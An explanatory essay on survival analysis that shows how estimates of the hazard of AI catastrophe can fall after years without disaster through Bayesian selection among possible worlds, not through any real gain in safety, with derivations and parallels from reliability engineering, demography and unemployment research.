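# Why the estimated hazard of AI catastrophe can fall without any gain in safety

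## What is a hazard rate, and what does it say about AI catastrophe?

A hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. It comes from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long it takes for an event to happen. Demographers apply it to deaths, engineers to breakdowns, and economists to spells of unemployment. Researchers have also begun to apply it to catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), which has never happened and could happen only once.

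Writers on AI risk use "catastrophe" for several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on without meaningful control over their future. It treats disasters that people could recover from separately. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single outcome, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The choice makes little difference to the mathematics, because each of these outcomes is permanent. Such a catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases. People in the AI industry call their guesses at the odds "p(doom)", but, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, no scientific method exists for determining them. Any figure for the yearly risk is therefore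 a judgement or an illustration.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

The survival function, written S(t), is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. To get it from the hazard rate, cut the period up into many short intervals. If the hazard rate at some moment is λ, the chance of getting through a short interval of length Δ is about 1 − λΔ. Getting through the whole period means getting through every interval in turn, so these chances multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and as the intervals shrink the result becomes exact:

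$$S(t) = e^{-H(t)}, \qquad H(t) = \int_0^t \lambda(s)\,ds.$$

H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time. It is not a probability and can exceed 1. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if catastrophe has not already happened. Conversely, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

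Now take a hazard that everyone knows to be 5 percent a year and that never changes.

| Years | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 22.3% | 77.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Within 30 years the chance of catastrophe is about 78 percent, and within a century it is close to certainty. (Someone who treats the 5 percent as a separate throw of the dice each year, and multiplies 0.95 by itself thirty times, gets 78.5 percent. The small gap comes from counting in whole years.)

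The hazard rate is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year, for people who have survived to that year. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short internal paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, distinguishes this from the chance, as seen from the start, that the catastrophe falls in that particular year. In the example, the chance in year zero that the catastrophe will fall in the thirtieth year is only about 1.1 percent, because it would probably have come earlier. But people who reach the thirtieth year still face a 5 percent chance of catastrophe that year, so the 1.1 percent figure does not measure how safe they are. When researchers speak of a falling hazard, they mean a fall in the chance for survivors.

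If the hazard is constant, the expected wait for a catastrophe does not depend on how much time has already passed. Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) describes this pattern as memoryless. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, the expected wait is 20 years at the outset and still 20 years after a century without a catastrophe.

Some proposals for regulating AI already use hazard rates. *How to pace the US frontier*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, suggests that governments could require each leading AI company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. In its worked example, full-speed progress over 18 months carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to around 40 percent. That roughly matches the proposed limit, since three companies each incurring 1 percent a month for 18 months give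 a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. The group calls the limit enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which limit the chance of catastrophic failure in an aircraft to one in a billion per flight-hour.

Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes state hazard, which builds up for as long as a dangerous system is in use, from step hazard, which comes with each advance to a stronger system, regardless of how long the advance takes. A year in which companies train much stronger models may therefore carry more risk than a year without such advances. Exposure is the general term for the amount of risk-bearing activity lived through. It can be measured in years or weighted by the capability of the AI systems in use.

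### The argument for near-certain catastrophe

As the table illustrates, if the yearly hazard is constant and above zero, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the probability of survival falls towards zero. The size of the hazard affects only how long this takes. The chance of catastrophe reaches 95 percent after about 60 years at a hazard of 5 percent a year, and after about 3,000 years at 0.1 percent. On this view, a good safety record in the early decades is no reassurance about the long run, because the risk recurs every year and a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

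The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a well-known version of roughly this argument. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he compared lasting control of advanced AI to a perpetual motion machine. He said people would need a "perpetual safety machine" and put the chances of building one close to zero. He does not state a constant yearly rate, but the word "perpetual" is central to the comparison, because a system that must never fail has to keep its hazard vanishingly low for ever.

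Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) generalise the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their hazard rate depends on the level of technology and may rise or fall as technology advances. They show that civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over the whole future is finite. Roughly, this requires that the world eventually keeps getting safer. If the hazard rate settles at any fixed level above zero, civilisation has no chance of lasting indefinitely.

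The hazard may fall over time. One contributor to *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects to picturing the risk as repeated draws from an urn that contains a ball marked extinction. The contributor argues that if a laboratory built safe and very capable AI, the result might be a stable situation with no further draws. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds it strange to assume constant risk, because killing everyone should be harder when there are vastly more people.

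Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the hazard could fall. As a society grows richer, it values an extra unit of consumption less and its future more, so it becomes willing to give up more consumption for safety. Under sensible policy, the hazard can then rise with new technology, peak and decline. Many writers call such a temporary stretch of high risk a "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner report the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that supporters of the idea have mostly asserted it without much defence, and their own answer relies on a planner who responds well to danger. Whether the hazard is falling, or will fall, is an empirical question, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to answer it.

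### Two ways for an estimate to fall

An assessor might put the hazard of AI catastrophe at 5 percent a year, see no catastrophe for two decades, and then lower the estimate to 2 percent. Two quite different things could explain the change.

The estimated hazard might fall because the world has become safer. For example, researchers may have learned to check what AI systems are aiming at, or governments may have shut down the riskiest projects. In that case, the danger people face each year has actually dropped.

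In the other story, nobody has made AI development any safer. The assessor initially thought it might be very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all. Twenty years of survival are more likely if it is hardly dangerous, so the assessor gives that possibility more weight and lowers the estimate, although the danger itself has not changed.

Ord illustrates the difference with a radioactive particle of unknown half-life. The longer the particle goes without decaying, the more likely it is to have a long half-life, and so the longer one should expect it to last. The observer's estimate of the half-life rises even though the particle itself has not changed.

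Statisticians first met the same effect in groups, where it is easier to see. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) uses the example of people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. The rate would decline even if each person's hazard stayed constant, as long as some had reformed and others were incorrigible, because the incorrigible would reoffend early and leave the count. Such a change in a group's make-up, which occurs because high-hazard members are less likely to remain in it, is called selection.

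The classic statement of this idea in reliability engineering is Frank Proschan's 1963 paper, *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, which showed how pooled records from a fleet of aircraft could show a falling failure rate even though no single aircraft's failure rate was falling. The demographers Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, applied the idea to human death rates and introduced the term "frailty" for the unobserved factor that puts one person at more risk than another. They found that methods which ignore such differences underestimate how fast individuals age. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, trace strands of the research back to an 1838 study of judicial decisions and note that researchers in different fields discovered key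 parts of the mathematics independently.

The same ambiguity has recently turned up in measurements of AI systems, where the hazard is of failing a task rather than of dying. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an AI agent working through a long task faces a constant hazard of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Later analyses found that a falling hazard fit the data better, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates across a collection of tasks cannot establish this, because agents might become less likely to fail as they progress or the tasks might just differ in difficulty.

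### One civilisation, two possible worlds

AI catastrophe concerns only one civilisation, so there is no population from which fragile members drop out. The differences that matter are between hypotheses about how high that civilisation's hazard is.

Let a world be one hypothesis about how dangerous AI development is. Exactly one world is the actual one, but nobody knows which. A world hazard is the hazard rate that would hold if a given world were actual. Before taking survival into account, a person gives each world a prior probability, meaning a degree of belief, or credence, that it is the actual one. After learning that no catastrophe has happened by time t, the person revises this to a posterior probability. The aggregate hazard is the average of the world hazards, with the posterior probabilities as weights:

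$$\bar\lambda(t) = \sum_i P(\text{world } i \mid \text{no catastrophe by } t)\;\lambda_i(t).$$

Statisticians call a weighted average of several probability distributions a mixture. In Proschan's case, each distribution described an aircraft and was weighted by that aircraft's share of the fleet, whereas here each describes a possible world and is weighted by our degree of belief in that world.

Yampolskiy's interview illustrates the difference between a risk within a world and doubt about which world we are in. When the interviewer asked why he did not put the chance of doom at 100 percent, he replied that his argument might contain a mistake and that there might be a way to build the safety machine after all. The small chance he leaves for survival is therefore, at least in part, his credence that our world is safer than he thinks. He was not describing the chance of surviving by luck in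 a world as dangerous as he believes ours to be.

A simple model has two possible worlds, each with a prior probability of one half. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year in the safer world and 10 percent a year in the dangerous one. Both hazards stay constant forever, so the real hazard cannot fall. It matters a lot which world we are in, because over 30 years the chance of catastrophe is about 3 percent in the safer world and about 95 percent in the dangerous one.

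The aggregate hazard starts halfway between the two, at 5.05 percent a year. That is almost exactly the rate in the table above, although neither world has a hazard near it. Two people could therefore both answer "about 5 percent a year" when one knows the rate is 5 percent and the other is unsure whether it is 0.1 percent or 10 percent. If a decade then passes without a catastrophe, only the second person has a reason to change their answer.

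## Why does a mixture of constant hazards have a falling hazard?

Someone who is unsure whether the hazard is 0.1 percent or 10 percent a year should lower their estimate after a decade without a catastrophe, and probability theory determines by how much. The calculation takes three steps and works for any number of worlds and any prior, as long as the hazard within each world stays constant.

### The derivation

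If a world's hazard is λ and never changes, the chance of surviving to time t in that world is e^(−λt). A person who does not know λ has to average this chance over all the worlds, weighting each world by its prior probability:

$$S(t) = E\left[e^{-\lambda t}\right].$$

E is the expectation, or probability-weighted average, and λ is now uncertain. With two equally likely worlds that have annual hazards of 0.1 percent and 10 percent, S(t) is half of e^(−0.001t) plus half of e^(−0.1t), which is 67.9 percent at ten years.

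The formula averages the survival probabilities, which gives a different result from calculating survival from the average hazard. A hazard known to be 5.05 percent a year gives only a 60.4 percent chance of surviving ten years. *Hazard and Survival*, a worked example in statistics, shows the same gap with two coin-flipping devices. One flips heads half the time. The other flips heads either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Both devices give a 50 percent chance of heads on a single flip. The chance of two heads in a row is 25 percent for the first device and 26 percent for the second, the average of 36 and 16. The extra percentage point, or 0.01, is the variance of the unknown probability, 0.1 squared. Variance in an unknown constant hazard likewise makes surviving several years more likely than it would be if the hazard were known to equal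 its average.

The next step is to get the aggregate hazard, written h(t) for short, from the survival function. A hazard rate is the speed at which survival falls, as a fraction of the survival that remains, or −S′(t)/S(t). Differentiating e^(−λt) brings down a factor of −λ, so

$$h(t) = \frac{E\left[\lambda e^{-\lambda t}\right]}{E\left[e^{-\lambda t}\right]} = E[\lambda \mid \text{survival to } t].$$

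The fraction weights each world by its prior probability times the chance of surviving to t in that world, then divides by the total so the weights add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, these weights are the worlds' posterior probabilities given survival to t.

Differentiating once more, with the quotient rule, gives the slope:

$$h'(t) = -\left(E[\lambda^2 \mid \text{survival to } t] - E[\lambda \mid \text{survival to } t]^2\right) = -\mathrm{Var}(\lambda \mid \text{survival to } t).$$

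Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it cannot be negative. The slope therefore cannot be positive, and the estimate never rises as long as no catastrophe happens. It stays level only if every world with any weight has the same hazard λ. Survival multiplies a world's weight by e^(−λt), which can become tiny but never reaches zero. A person who starts out uncertain about λ therefore stays uncertain, and their estimate keeps falling, however slowly.

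Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, prove a more general version, with an extra term for hazards that change within each group. With constant hazards that term is zero. They also give a formula that helps to explain why the variance appears. People who die at a given moment are frailer on average than the people alive at that moment, by a factor of one plus the squared coefficient of variation. (The squared coefficient of variation is the variance divided by the square of the mean, a measure of relative spread.)

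In the two-world example, a catastrophe at the very start would be 99 percent likely to come from the dangerous world. The worlds where it strikes therefore have an average hazard of 9.90 percent, which is 4.85 percentage points above the overall average of 5.05 percent. Survival initially rules out such worlds at a rate of 5.05 percent a year, so the overall average falls by 5.05 percent of 4.85 points, or 0.245 points, a year. The variance formula gives the same figure.

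The result can also be proved without using the slope. A hazard falls whenever the logarithm of the survival function curves upwards, a property called log-convexity. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026), a paper on measures of statistical spread, uses Hölder's inequality to show that a mixture of log-convex survival functions is itself log-convex. A constant hazard is the borderline case, because the logarithm of its survival function is a straight line. In the two-world example, the chance of surviving the first decade is 68 percent. The chance of surviving the second is 82 percent for people who survived the first, and the chance of surviving the third is 91 percent for people who survived the first two. With a known constant hazard, all three chances would be the same.

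### The two worlds solved

The odds of the dangerous world against the safer one start at 1 to 1. After t years of survival, they are e^(−0.099t) to 1, where 0.099 is the difference between the two hazards. Each decade without a catastrophe therefore cuts the odds to about 37 percent of what they were.

| Years survived | Probability of the dangerous world | Aggregate hazard per year | Speed of the fall (percentage points per year) |
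|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% | 0.245 |
| 10 | 27% | 2.78% | 0.194 |
| 20 | 12% | 1.30% | 0.104 |
| 30 | 4.9% | 0.58% | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.17% | 0.007 |

After fifty years the estimate is about a thirtieth of its starting value. The hazard is still 10 percent in the dangerous world and 0.1 percent in the safer one. Only the weights have changed, by enough to bring the estimate close to the safer world's hazard.

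How fast the aggregate hazard falls depends heavily on how far apart the worlds' hazards are. *Hazard and Survival* gives a medical example in which a tumour turns malignant at a rate of 1 percent a year in half of patients and 3 percent a year in the other half. A patient who does not know which group they are in starts with a risk of 2 percent a year, which falls to 1.99, 1.98, 1.97 and 1.96 percent in the following years if the tumour does not turn malignant. The variance formula gives the same rate of decline, since each group is one percentage point from the mean, and 0.01 squared is 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point per year. The two worlds in the table are 9.9 points apart instead of 2, so their aggregate hazard starts to fall about 25 times as fast.

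In an intermediate case from Vaupel and Yashin, four-fifths of a population have a hazard of 6 percent and one-fifth have a hazard of 1 percent, so the average starts at 5 percent, almost the same as in the table. After 30 years it is still about 3.4 percent, compared with 0.58 percent in the two-world example. Two assessors can therefore start with nearly the same estimate, see the same 30 years of survival, and end up with estimates that differ by a factor of almost six, because they spread their initial belief differently across the possible hazards.

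The fall is not always fastest at the beginning. If a pessimist gives the dangerous world a prior probability of 99 percent, there is little variance at first because almost all the probability is on one world. The pessimist's estimate therefore falls slowly, from 9.9 to 9.3 percent after 20 years of survival. But the odds on the dangerous world shrink at the same rate as before. They reach 1 to 1 after about 46 years, and from then on the pessimist's estimate follows the table with a 46-year delay. By year 70 it is about 1 percent. On the pessimist's own prior, though, the chance of surviving the first 46 years was only about 2 percent.

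### Why this is not a paradox

Reliability engineers have long found the result puzzling. Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, considered a device whose hazard is constant but unknown. He showed that, whatever the prior, the forecast of its lifetime has a falling hazard. His Bayesian explanation is that the longer the device runs, the more likely it is that its hazard is low.

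Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993), in *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, gave a simpler version in which time passes in separate steps, and also found that the predicted failure rate can only go down. If each period brings a fixed but unknown chance of failure, surviving one period lowers the estimate by the variance of that chance divided by the current probability of surviving the period. In the tumour case this is 0.0001 divided by 0.98, which lowers the estimate from 2 percent to just under 1.99 percent.

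Both of these explanations depend on someone revising a belief. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, offered one that does not. (An exponential distribution is the distribution of lifetimes under a constant hazard.) Mi showed that the share of strong members, those with low hazards, grows over time while the share of weak members shrinks. The average hazard therefore falls even though each member's hazard stays constant. Mi noted that people sometimes see this result as a paradox. It looks like one because an average of constants is itself constant when the weights are fixed.

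The same shift in shares explains the records of aircraft air-conditioning failures that Proschan studied. Many of the systems just back from repair belonged to aircraft with unreliable systems. Those systems usually failed again sooner, so most of the systems that had run for a long time since their last failure belonged to the other, more reliable aircraft.

Vaupel and Yashin give a more everyday example, in which an anthropologist watches the price of tomatoes fall steadily over a market day. The price falls because customers buy the best tomatoes first, so those left on the stall are worse on average. Individual tomatoes hardly change from one hour to the next, though someone who saw only the falling price might guess that they spoil quickly.

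The falling hazard seems paradoxical if we keep using the original average after the mix has changed. Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005), in *On mixture failure rates ordering*, distinguish the plain average, which weights each group by its starting share, from the mixture's true hazard, which weights each group by its share of the survivors. They prove that the true hazard is below the plain average at every later time, provided that the groups keep the same order of risk. In the two-world example, the plain average stays at 5.05 percent, while the true hazard falls to 0.17 percent after 50 years. Finkelstein and Esaulova also describe the gap as a statistical artefact, since mixing groups does not change the individuals in them.

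### Gamma, uniform and Laplace priors

An example with two worlds is easy to follow, but few people believe the hazard must take one of exactly two values. A more realistic prior spreads belief over a continuous range of hazards, and for some such priors the aggregate hazard has a simple formula.

Researchers on frailty most often use the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers. Its density is proportional to λ^(k−1)e^(−bλ), where k controls the shape and b the scale, and its mean is k/b. Surviving to time t multiplies the density by e^(−λt). The result is another gamma distribution with the same k and with b + t in place of b, so its mean is k/(b + t). If m is the starting mean and σ² is the squared coefficient of variation, which for a gamma distribution equals 1/k, this becomes

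$$h(t) = \frac{m}{1 + \sigma^2 m t}.$$

The formula is easier to read as a reciprocal, 1/h(t) = 1/m + σ²t. With a mean of 5 percent a year and σ² equal to 1, the reciprocal of the hazard starts at 20 years and grows by one year for every year survived. The hazard is 1 in 20 a year at the start, 1 in 40 after 20 years and 1 in 100 after 80 years. With σ² equal to 0.1, the hazard would take 200 years to fall by half.

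With a gamma prior, the uncertainty about the hazard stays the same relative to the estimate, however far the estimate falls. This is mathematically convenient, but Vaupel and Missov report a deeper reason for using the gamma distribution. For a wide class of starting distributions, the distribution of frailty among the survivors approaches a gamma distribution as the proportion still alive approaches zero.

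Until then the shape can matter a lot. Vaupel and Yashin compared gamma and log-normal distributions, each with a mean and variance of 1. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve.) If individual hazards are constant, their figures imply that when a tenth of the population is left, its hazard has fallen to a tenth of its starting value under the gamma distribution, but only to about 30 percent under the log-normal.

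Another natural choice is to treat every hazard between 0 and some maximum K as equally likely, as Ord does. Averaging e^(−λt) over this range gives S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), and the aggregate hazard is

$$h(t) = \frac{1}{t} - \frac{K}{e^{Kt} - 1}.$$

This hazard starts at K/2, the middle of the range. The second term soon becomes negligible, leaving a hazard of roughly 1/t, which does not depend on K. Someone who thought the hazard might be as high as 10 percent a year and someone who thought it might be as high as 50 percent would both put it at about 1 percent a year after a century without a catastrophe. Both would also give about even odds of surviving another century, because S(t) is now close to 1/(Kt) and halves whenever t doubles. Ord links this to the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more.

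A much older version of the uniform prior comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow if it has risen on each of the past n days. The observed frequency of failure is zero, but zero is plainly too confident an answer. Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown proportion p of black balls, every proportion from 0 to 1 being equally likely. Someone draws n balls, returning each one to the urn, and all of them are white. The chance that the next ball is black is then

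$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of drawing a black ball is 1/2 before the first draw, 1/12 after 10 white balls, and 1/52 after 50, although the contents of the urn never change.

If each draw stands for a year of AI development, the rule starts from a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year, which hardly anyone believes. A uniform prior from 0 to 10.1 percent starts from about 5 percent. But after 50 years without a catastrophe, the two give nearly the same chance for the next year, 1.92 percent under the rule and 1.93 percent under the narrower prior.

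### The long run depends on the safest worlds

The priors come to agree because survival keeps shifting weight towards the low end of the range. After survival to time t, the odds of a more dangerous world against a safer one are multiplied by e^(−Δt), where Δ is the gap between their hazards. However small the gap and however lopsided the prior, these odds eventually approach zero, so the aggregate hazard tends to the lowest hazard that has any weight.

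Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005), in *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates*, credit the constant-hazard case to earlier work by Clarotti and Spizzichino and extend it to a broad class of lifetimes. They prove that, under mild conditions, a mixture's long-run behaviour depends only on the lower end of the starting distribution. If the lowest possible hazard is a value a above zero, the aggregate hazard tends to a.

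If the range of possible hazards extends to zero, the aggregate hazard keeps falling towards zero, at a rate that depends on the prior's density near zero. When that density behaves like λ^α, with α greater than −1, the aggregate hazard eventually behaves like (α + 1)/t. A uniform prior has α = 0, which gives 1/t. If the density near zero is proportional to λ, then α = 1 and the long-run estimate is twice as high, at 2/t. For a gamma prior, the long-run estimate is 1/(σ²t), which does not contain the mean m, so the person's original best guess about the hazard eventually has no effect.

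The table below compares three priors, each with an estimated hazard that starts at 5.05 percent. The first is the pair of worlds at 0.1 and 10 percent, the second is a gamma prior with σ² equal to 1, and the third is uniform between 0 and 10.1 percent.

| Years survived | Two worlds | Gamma | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 2.78% | 3.36% | 4.21% |
| 50 | 0.17% | 1.43% | 1.93% |
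| 100 | 0.10% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.098% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.010% | 0.010% |

For the first few centuries the two-world estimate is by far the lowest, because its prior has no worlds between the very safe and the very dangerous. Once survival has nearly ruled out the dangerous world, the estimate is close to the safer world's hazard. The other priors include worlds with hazards of 1 or 2 percent, which take much longer to rule out. After about a thousand years all three estimates are close together. The two-world estimate then stays at 0.1 percent, because its prior contains no safer world, while the other two keep falling.

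The variance of the prior is a reliable guide only to how fast the hazard falls at first. Finkelstein and Esaulova prove that if two priors have the same mean, the one with the larger variance initially gives the lower hazard, but this ordering need not last. The gamma prior in the table has a slightly larger variance than the two-world prior, so its hazard starts out falling faster, but the two-world hazard drops below it within the first year.

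The most optimistic part of a prior therefore eventually determines the estimate, though this can take a long time and that part may rest on very little evidence. Suppose someone with the two-world prior moves 1 percent of their belief to a third world with a hazard of 0.001 percent a year, keeping the rest equally divided between the original two. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the estimate is 0.166 percent, compared with 0.170 percent without the third world. After 10,000 such years, it is about 0.0012 percent, compared with 0.1 percent without the third world.

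## How do other fields tell selection from real change?

Engineers, demographers, economists and epidemiologists have all had to work out whether a falling hazard came from selection or from a real change. They could rarely tell from survival data alone. When they succeeded, they also had other information, and the kind varied by field.

### Two explanations for one curve

Imagine two factories, each with thousands of machines. In the first, the machines are identical and each becomes more reliable with use, so that its hazard after t years is m/(1 + σ²mt). In the second, no machine ever changes, but the machines differ from one another. Their constant hazards follow a gamma distribution with mean m and squared coefficient of variation σ². The share of machines still running after t years is the same in both factories:

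$$S(t) = (1 + \sigma^2 m t)^{-1/\sigma^2}.$$

If m is 5 percent a year and σ² is 1, half the machines in each factory are still running after 20 years and a fifth after 80. An inspector who knows only when each machine first broke down cannot tell the factories apart, however many machines there are.

The problem is general because, as Vaupel and Yashin point out, a population of identical members could have exactly the same survival curve as any mixed population. They call this fact remarkable and credit it with making demography, actuarial statistics and epidemiology possible, because anyone who cares only about the group as a whole can ignore the differences within it.

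A mixture of constant hazards can explain many falling hazard curves, but not all. The mathematician Sergei Bernstein proved in the late 1920s that a survival curve can come from such a mixture if and only if it falls, the fall keeps slowing, the slowing itself keeps slowing, and so on without end. In other words, each derivative has the opposite sign to the one before. The curve shared by the two factories meets this condition, as do many of the smooth declining curves that statisticians often fit.

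The theorem also implies that the hazard of a mixture of constant hazards can't hold steady and then drop, because it begins to fall at once. If a hazard stays at 5 percent for ten years and then drops suddenly to 2 percent, that points to a real event, such as a new maintenance routine. But it takes many failures to detect a sharp step in noisy data, and the inference holds only if each member's hazard is constant. If the members' hazards can vary over time, either selection or real change could explain any curve.

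### Repeated failures of the same machine

We can tell the two factories apart once broken machines return from repair, assuming a repair restores a machine to its original condition. In the first factory, a repaired machine's hazard goes back to 5 percent, however long it ran before it failed. In the second, the length of the first run is evidence about what sort of machine it is, so a machine that ran for 80 years has an expected hazard of 2 percent after the repair, while one that failed after five years has an expected hazard of 8 percent.

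Proschan had data of this kind because aircraft air conditioning systems failed, went back into service and failed again. He could therefore check the intervals between failures separately for each jet, and he found that they fitted a constant hazard, with a different rate for each jet.

A hypothetical fleet shows how large the effect can be. Half the aircraft have systems that fail on average every 50 flying hours, and the other half have systems that fail every 200 hours. For the same flying time, the unreliable half produces four times as many failures, so it supplies 80 percent of the intervals between failures in the pooled record. The pooled hazard is 1.7 percent an hour just after a repair. It falls to 1.2 percent among systems that have gone 100 hours without failing, and to 0.75 percent among those that have gone 200 hours. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that newly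 repaired systems need a settling-in period, and ground aircraft for useless tests.

The method assumes that each repair restores a system to its earlier condition. If an aircraft's systems got worse with every repair, the intervals between failures would shorten over time, and pooling them would create a mixture within a single aircraft. A short record for one aircraft is also weak evidence that its hazard is constant, since a modest rise or fall would not show up. Proschan's explanation is convincing mainly because the differences between aircraft were enough on their own to produce the pooled pattern.

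### Death rates in extreme old age

People die only once, so demographers can't observe a second interval for the same person. They have argued for decades about a slowing in the rise of death rates at old ages, which could come from selection.

The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found in 1825 that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. They double about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, but after about age 80 they rise more slowly than Gompertz's law predicts, and at the most extreme ages they may level off. *Decelerating Mortality Rates in Older Ages and its Prospects through Lee-Carter Approach* sets out two possible explanations. The heterogeneity hypothesis attributes the slowing to selection. The individual-risk hypothesis is that each person's risk really does rise more slowly in extreme old age.

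The first explanation requires only small differences between people. In the model that Vaupel and Yashin analyse, each person's hazard is a fixed frailty multiplied by a term that rises exponentially at rate b. Frailty follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance σ², and the population's death rate eventually levels off at b/σ². If each person's hazard doubles every eight years, b is about 0.087. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* recounts that some researchers have estimated a constant hazard of 0.70 a year after age 110, an annual chance of dying of about one half. A σ² of about 0.12 would produce that plateau. The death rate after 110 would then be flat even though each person's risk kept doubling every eight years, whereas under the individual-risk hypothesis each person's risk has stopped doubling.

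How much people are assumed to differ in frailty also affects what a survival curve implies for one person. Vaupel and Yashin took a cohort in which half the members reach 73 and one in a hundred reaches 95. A person of average frailty has a one in a hundred chance of reaching 93 if people differ little (σ² of 0.1), but the same chance of reaching only 84 if they differ a lot (σ² of 1).

One possible test relies on selection depending on how many people have died. If adult mortality falls, the frail survive longer, and the slowing of the rise in death rates should shift to later ages, as *Decelerating Mortality Rates* also predicts. But such a shift would not prove that selection was the cause, because it would also occur if people were ageing more slowly. Another approach is to study other species. *Deciphering death*, a commentary on Gompertz's work, notes that invertebrates also have mortality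 plateaus, and that their death rates may even decline at the highest ages. Experimenters can make the genes and living conditions of laboratory animals much more uniform than those of people, which leaves less room for selection, though animals raised together still differ.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Death rates for men and women converge in old age in most developed countries, and in American data from around 1980, Black people had lower reported mortality than white people after about age 75. Vaupel and Yashin list three possible causes: misreported ages, real differences in how fast people age, and heavier selection in the group with the higher death rate at younger ages.

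Researchers disagree about whether death rates really rise more slowly at the oldest ages. Böhnstedt, Gampe and Putter (2021), in *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration*, credit better records with revealing the slowdown, whereas *Late-life mortality is underestimated* attributes low recorded death rates to errors. A few people in their nineties recorded as over 105 would be enough to pull down the death rate for the over-105 group. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Human mortality at extreme age*, found that a constant hazard after age 108 describes French and Italian records well, but that their findings are also consistent with a Gompertz model.

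*Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders* reviews studies on both sides and argues that, if there is a plateau, ages at death among the very old must follow the distribution produced by combining gamma frailty with Gompertz's law. That distribution would fit the heterogeneity hypothesis, but it would also arise if people were identical and each person's own risk levelled off along the same curve as the population's. Most of the evidence shows that selection could be enough to explain the slowdown, but not that it is the actual cause.

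### An experiment on unemployment

Economists face this problem when they study how quickly unemployed people find work. In the United States, the short-term unemployed find work at a faster rate than the long-term unemployed. A long spell of unemployment may damage a person's chances, or the strongest candidates may find jobs quickly, so that those still looking after a year had poor chances from the start.

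Observational studies gave conflicting answers. A review of European research found little effect of unemployment duration once researchers controlled for observed characteristics, while a study of 5,000 young Americans with similar controls did find one. *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo, 2013) explains that such controls may fail because two job seekers who look alike to a researcher may look very different to an employer, who has seen the whole résumé.

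They therefore made up résumés and sent them to real online job advertisements in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas, for work in sales, customer service, administration and clerical support. J-PAL's *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports totals of 12,054 résumés and 3,040 openings. Kroft and his co-authors chose at random whether each applicant had a job and, if not, how long they had been out of work, from 1 to 36 months.

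Random assignment removes selection. An ordinary job seeker reaches the eighth month of unemployment only by failing to find work in the first seven, whereas the experiment assigned each applicant's length of unemployment at random. Any difference between the first and eighth months must then come from how employers respond to the gap in employment.

The share of applications that led to a callback for an interview fell from about 7 percent after one month of unemployment to about 4 percent after eight. Further months made almost no difference. A longer spell therefore reduces a person's chances, at least at this stage of hiring. The experiment leaves out what happens after the callback and anything that unemployment does to the job seeker, since an invented applicant cannot lose skills or give up looking. So it does not measure how much of the overall decline in job-finding comes from selection.

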